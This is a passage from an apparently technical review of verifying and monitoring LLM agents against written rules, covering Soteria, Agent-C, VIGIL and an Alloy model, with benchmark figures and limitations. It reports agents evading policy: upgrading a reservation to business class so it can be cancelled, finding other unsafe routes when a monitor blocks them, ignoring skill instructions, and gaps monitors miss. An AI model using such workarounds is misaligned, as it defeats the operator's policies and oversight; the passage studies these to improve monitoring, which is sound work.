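With each of the four language models, Soteria's success rate was between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points higher than the best other system's. Soteria costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan after every user message. A Toolathlon task is a single request, so one plan is enough.

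These figures come from one attempt per task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three revisions of each plan instead of eight, Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%. The next best system reached 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

### Finding the call at fault

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether agents follow the rules that come with "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for particular kinds of work. In the paper's main example, an agent processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. It estimates how the camera moved, stores the estimate, and uses it to pick out moving objects. A rule requires the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent validates only the final output. An error in the estimate could therefore go unnoticed and hide a pedestrian from the car's planner.

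VIGIL sends Z3 the record of the run and one rule at a time, written as a separate condition for each event. The record fixes every action, argument and result, and anything missing from it counts as not having happened. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", the run broke the rule. Z3 also returns a minimal core, which here contains only the condition on the step that used the estimate, so VIGIL can identify that step as the call to block. Since the record leaves no values for Z3 to find, a program could get the same result by evaluating each condition directly.

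A language model translates the skill's instructions into rules, using the names of the tools and arguments that occur in the run. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 69 of the 72 that contained a violation and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 harmless ones. A language model that judged the whole trace without a solver found 48 and wrongly flagged 5. One of VIGIL's false alarms came from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. The translation left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single event.

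Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alerts, of which they confirmed 34. In some of these runs, the agent ignored a clear instruction. One agent kept using Databricks' command-line tool after a version check had failed, although the skill told it to stop. In others, the instructions were at fault. A skill from NVIDIA set no limit on how often an agent could resubmit a failed job, so the agent kept using expensive processors.

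### Checking the tools without the agent

The Alloy model by Doshi and colleagues describes the calendar agent's three tools, which list events, change events and send emails, and labels each message by whether it is confidential and whether its source is trusted. It contains no language model and no recorded trace. The analyser can combine the tool calls in any way the Alloy model allows, so if the Alloy model describes the tools correctly, the result applies to any agent that uses them, however its neural network works.

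The analyser searches for a trace, up to a bounded size, in which private data reaches somebody who should not see it. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, giving the appointment as the reason.

The result also depends on the labels being correct, because an email may contain a private event title that somebody has labelled as public. Doshi and colleagues call their results preliminary and give no figures for the size of the search. They left the program that would intercept a real agent's calls and enforce the rules for future work.

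### What 100% conformance means

The perfect scores of Agent-C and Soteria refer to the rules that the researchers wrote as formulas. They follow largely from the design, since a monitor that blocks every call that would break a formula leaves few ways to break one. He and colleagues measured this by adding the parts of Soteria one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks without a violation | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: tasks without a violation | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
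|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| + Dafny | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| + ready-made plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| + monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verifying the plans prevented only a few violations, and the monitor prevented the rest. The share of tasks completed, with or without a violation, stayed between 54% and 62% throughout. The monitor therefore raised the success rate mainly by preventing violations in tasks that the agents would have completed anyway.

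Success rates are more informative than conformance, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. This finding rests on a single study, and both Agent-C and Soteria did much better. But Soteria also reduced task completion. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks without a guardrail, if violations are ignored, and 18.6% with Soteria.

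A perfect score also does not rule out harm that the formulas leave out. In one run without a guardrail, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that did not qualify. The agent upgraded it to business class, which does qualify, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but their two cancellation formulas allow it if the agent looks up the reservation again after the upgrade and confirms that none of its flights has been flown.

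### What a consistency check would add

If no trace can satisfy the rules, Agent-C blocks every call, and the agent can't end the conversation without an error. A company would notice this on the first day. Conflicts that arise only in certain situations are more dangerous because they can go unnoticed for a long time.

Suppose an agent must read every file back after writing it, as one of the Toolathlon rules requires, and the company adds a rule that the agent may not read anything in the payroll folder. Soteria's monitor would let the agent write a file to that folder, block it from reading the file, and report an unfulfilled duty at the end. Agent-C would block the write, because nothing the agent could do afterwards would obey both rules. This prevents the violation, but the agent can then never write to the folder, which the company may not have intended. In both cases the engineer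 sees a blocked call and still has to work out that two rules conflict.

A monitor that looks ahead can't prevent a conflict that the customer creates, as in the deletion example, because it can't stop the customer from asking. A consistency check that includes a request on hold finds this conflict before deployment, when the company can still decide which rule should take priority.

None of the four papers describes a systematic search for such conflicts in its main text. The manual review by He and colleagues compared the formulas with the policy, which does not show that the formulas are compatible with each other. Soteria tests whether each step of a plan is reachable. This is a satisfiability check, but it covers the plan's conditions and the tools' contracts, not the policy. VIGIL tests each rule separately, so it can't detect conflicts between rules. Doshi and colleagues come closest,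 because their analyser confirmed that the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants under the rules.

The experiments provide some indirect evidence that the rules are consistent. Whenever an agent completes a task without a violation, its trace is a model of the whole rule set. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 44 of the 50 airline tasks, so the airline formulas are consistent in at least those 44 situations. In the other six, the agent may have made a mistake, or the rules may have made success impossible. To find out which, an engineer could give a solver the facts of a failed task and have it search for a trace that completes the task and obeys the rules. If the solver finds one, the rules did not prevent success.

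### Turning models into test scenarios

A successful consistency check produces a model, which describes a situation and one way for the agent to behave in it. An engineer can then test a real agent in that situation.

Skandylas and Asplund turn models into scenarios on a large scale, although their networks are for security training and do not test an agent's rules. Alloy first lists the valid network layouts and then the possible contents of each subsystem, such as one web server and two clients. An ordinary program adds known vulnerabilities, goals for the attacker, and locked areas that the attacker needs a key, such as a password, to enter. It puts each key somewhere the attacker can reach before opening the lock, so the exercise can be solved. The scenarios run in a simulator or on virtual machines, and the published dataset contains 100,000 networks.

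For a customer-service agent, the model finder could produce customers, records, disputes and requests. A program would copy the records and disputes into a test database and turn the requests into instructions for a simulated user. It would leave out the actions the model gives the agent, because other responses may also be acceptable. After the conversation, a trace check would determine whether the agent obeyed the rules.

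The engineer can generate situations in which a mistake is likely. For the deletion policy, one customer might have two records, with a dispute about only one, and ask the company to delete the other. The agent breaks D2 if it confuses the two records, and D1 if it refuses to delete either. Some situations generated from the background facts alone may make the rules impossible to obey. A consistency check can identify these before the test, so that the engineer doesn't count them as the agent's failures.

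Passing such a test shows only that the agent obeyed the rules in that run. A language model may act differently the next time, or when the customer phrases the request differently. The formal scenario specifies who asks for what, but not how they phrase it. An engineer would therefore have to run each scenario several times with different wording, and include users who pressure the agent, as in the τ-bench experiments.

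### What the tests miss

A trace check can find only violations of the formulas it evaluates, so the cancellation after an upgrade to business class would pass however many scenarios the engineer generated. The check can also miss harm that occurs entirely in conversation if the trace records only tool calls. For example, an agent can falsely tell a customer that a refund is on its way without making a tool call.

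Tests can also rely on mistaken assumptions about the tools. Soteria's proofs assume that every tool fulfils its contract. The monitor stops the agent if a result contradicts the contract, but it can't recognise every wrong result. If the tool that checks for flown flights wrongly returns "true", the agent can cancel the reservation without violating the formula. A simulated tool built from the same contract would always return the right result, so the test would never reveal the problem. Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the data while it checks a call. If a customer opens a dispute just after the check, the agent may still delete the record.

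Finally, some behaviour is never recorded as an event. In one violation that VIGIL missed, an agent ran the script secure_archive.py, which created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file, although a rule required an integrity check in between. VIGIL recorded that the agent started the script, but not what the script did. Li and colleagues suggest recording more of what happens inside the sandbox, so that a monitor could treat the script's file operations as events.
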